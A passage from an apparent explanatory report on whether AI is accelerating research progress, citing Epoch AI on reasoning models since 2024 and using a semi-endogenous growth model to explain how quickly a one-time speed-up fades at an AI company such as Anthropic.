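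The acceleration may also have started for another reason. Epoch AI finds that several measures of AI capability began to improve faster around the release of reasoning models in 2024. These models work through a problem in steps before answering, and their arrival could have sped up progress without AI doing much of the research. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may be smaller on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

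Even a well-measured doubling would not be enough by itself to determine the long-run outcome, because the extra growth from a one-time gain fades in a semi-endogenous model. Half of it disappears in about ten years when research effort grows by 4% a year, but in about seven months at an AI company whose research effort doubles every year. Whether a speed-up lasts should therefore be clear much sooner in AI research than in national statistics. For the pace at Anthropic to stay twice as high, AI's contribution has to keep growing, as Cotra notes, unless computing power grows faster.
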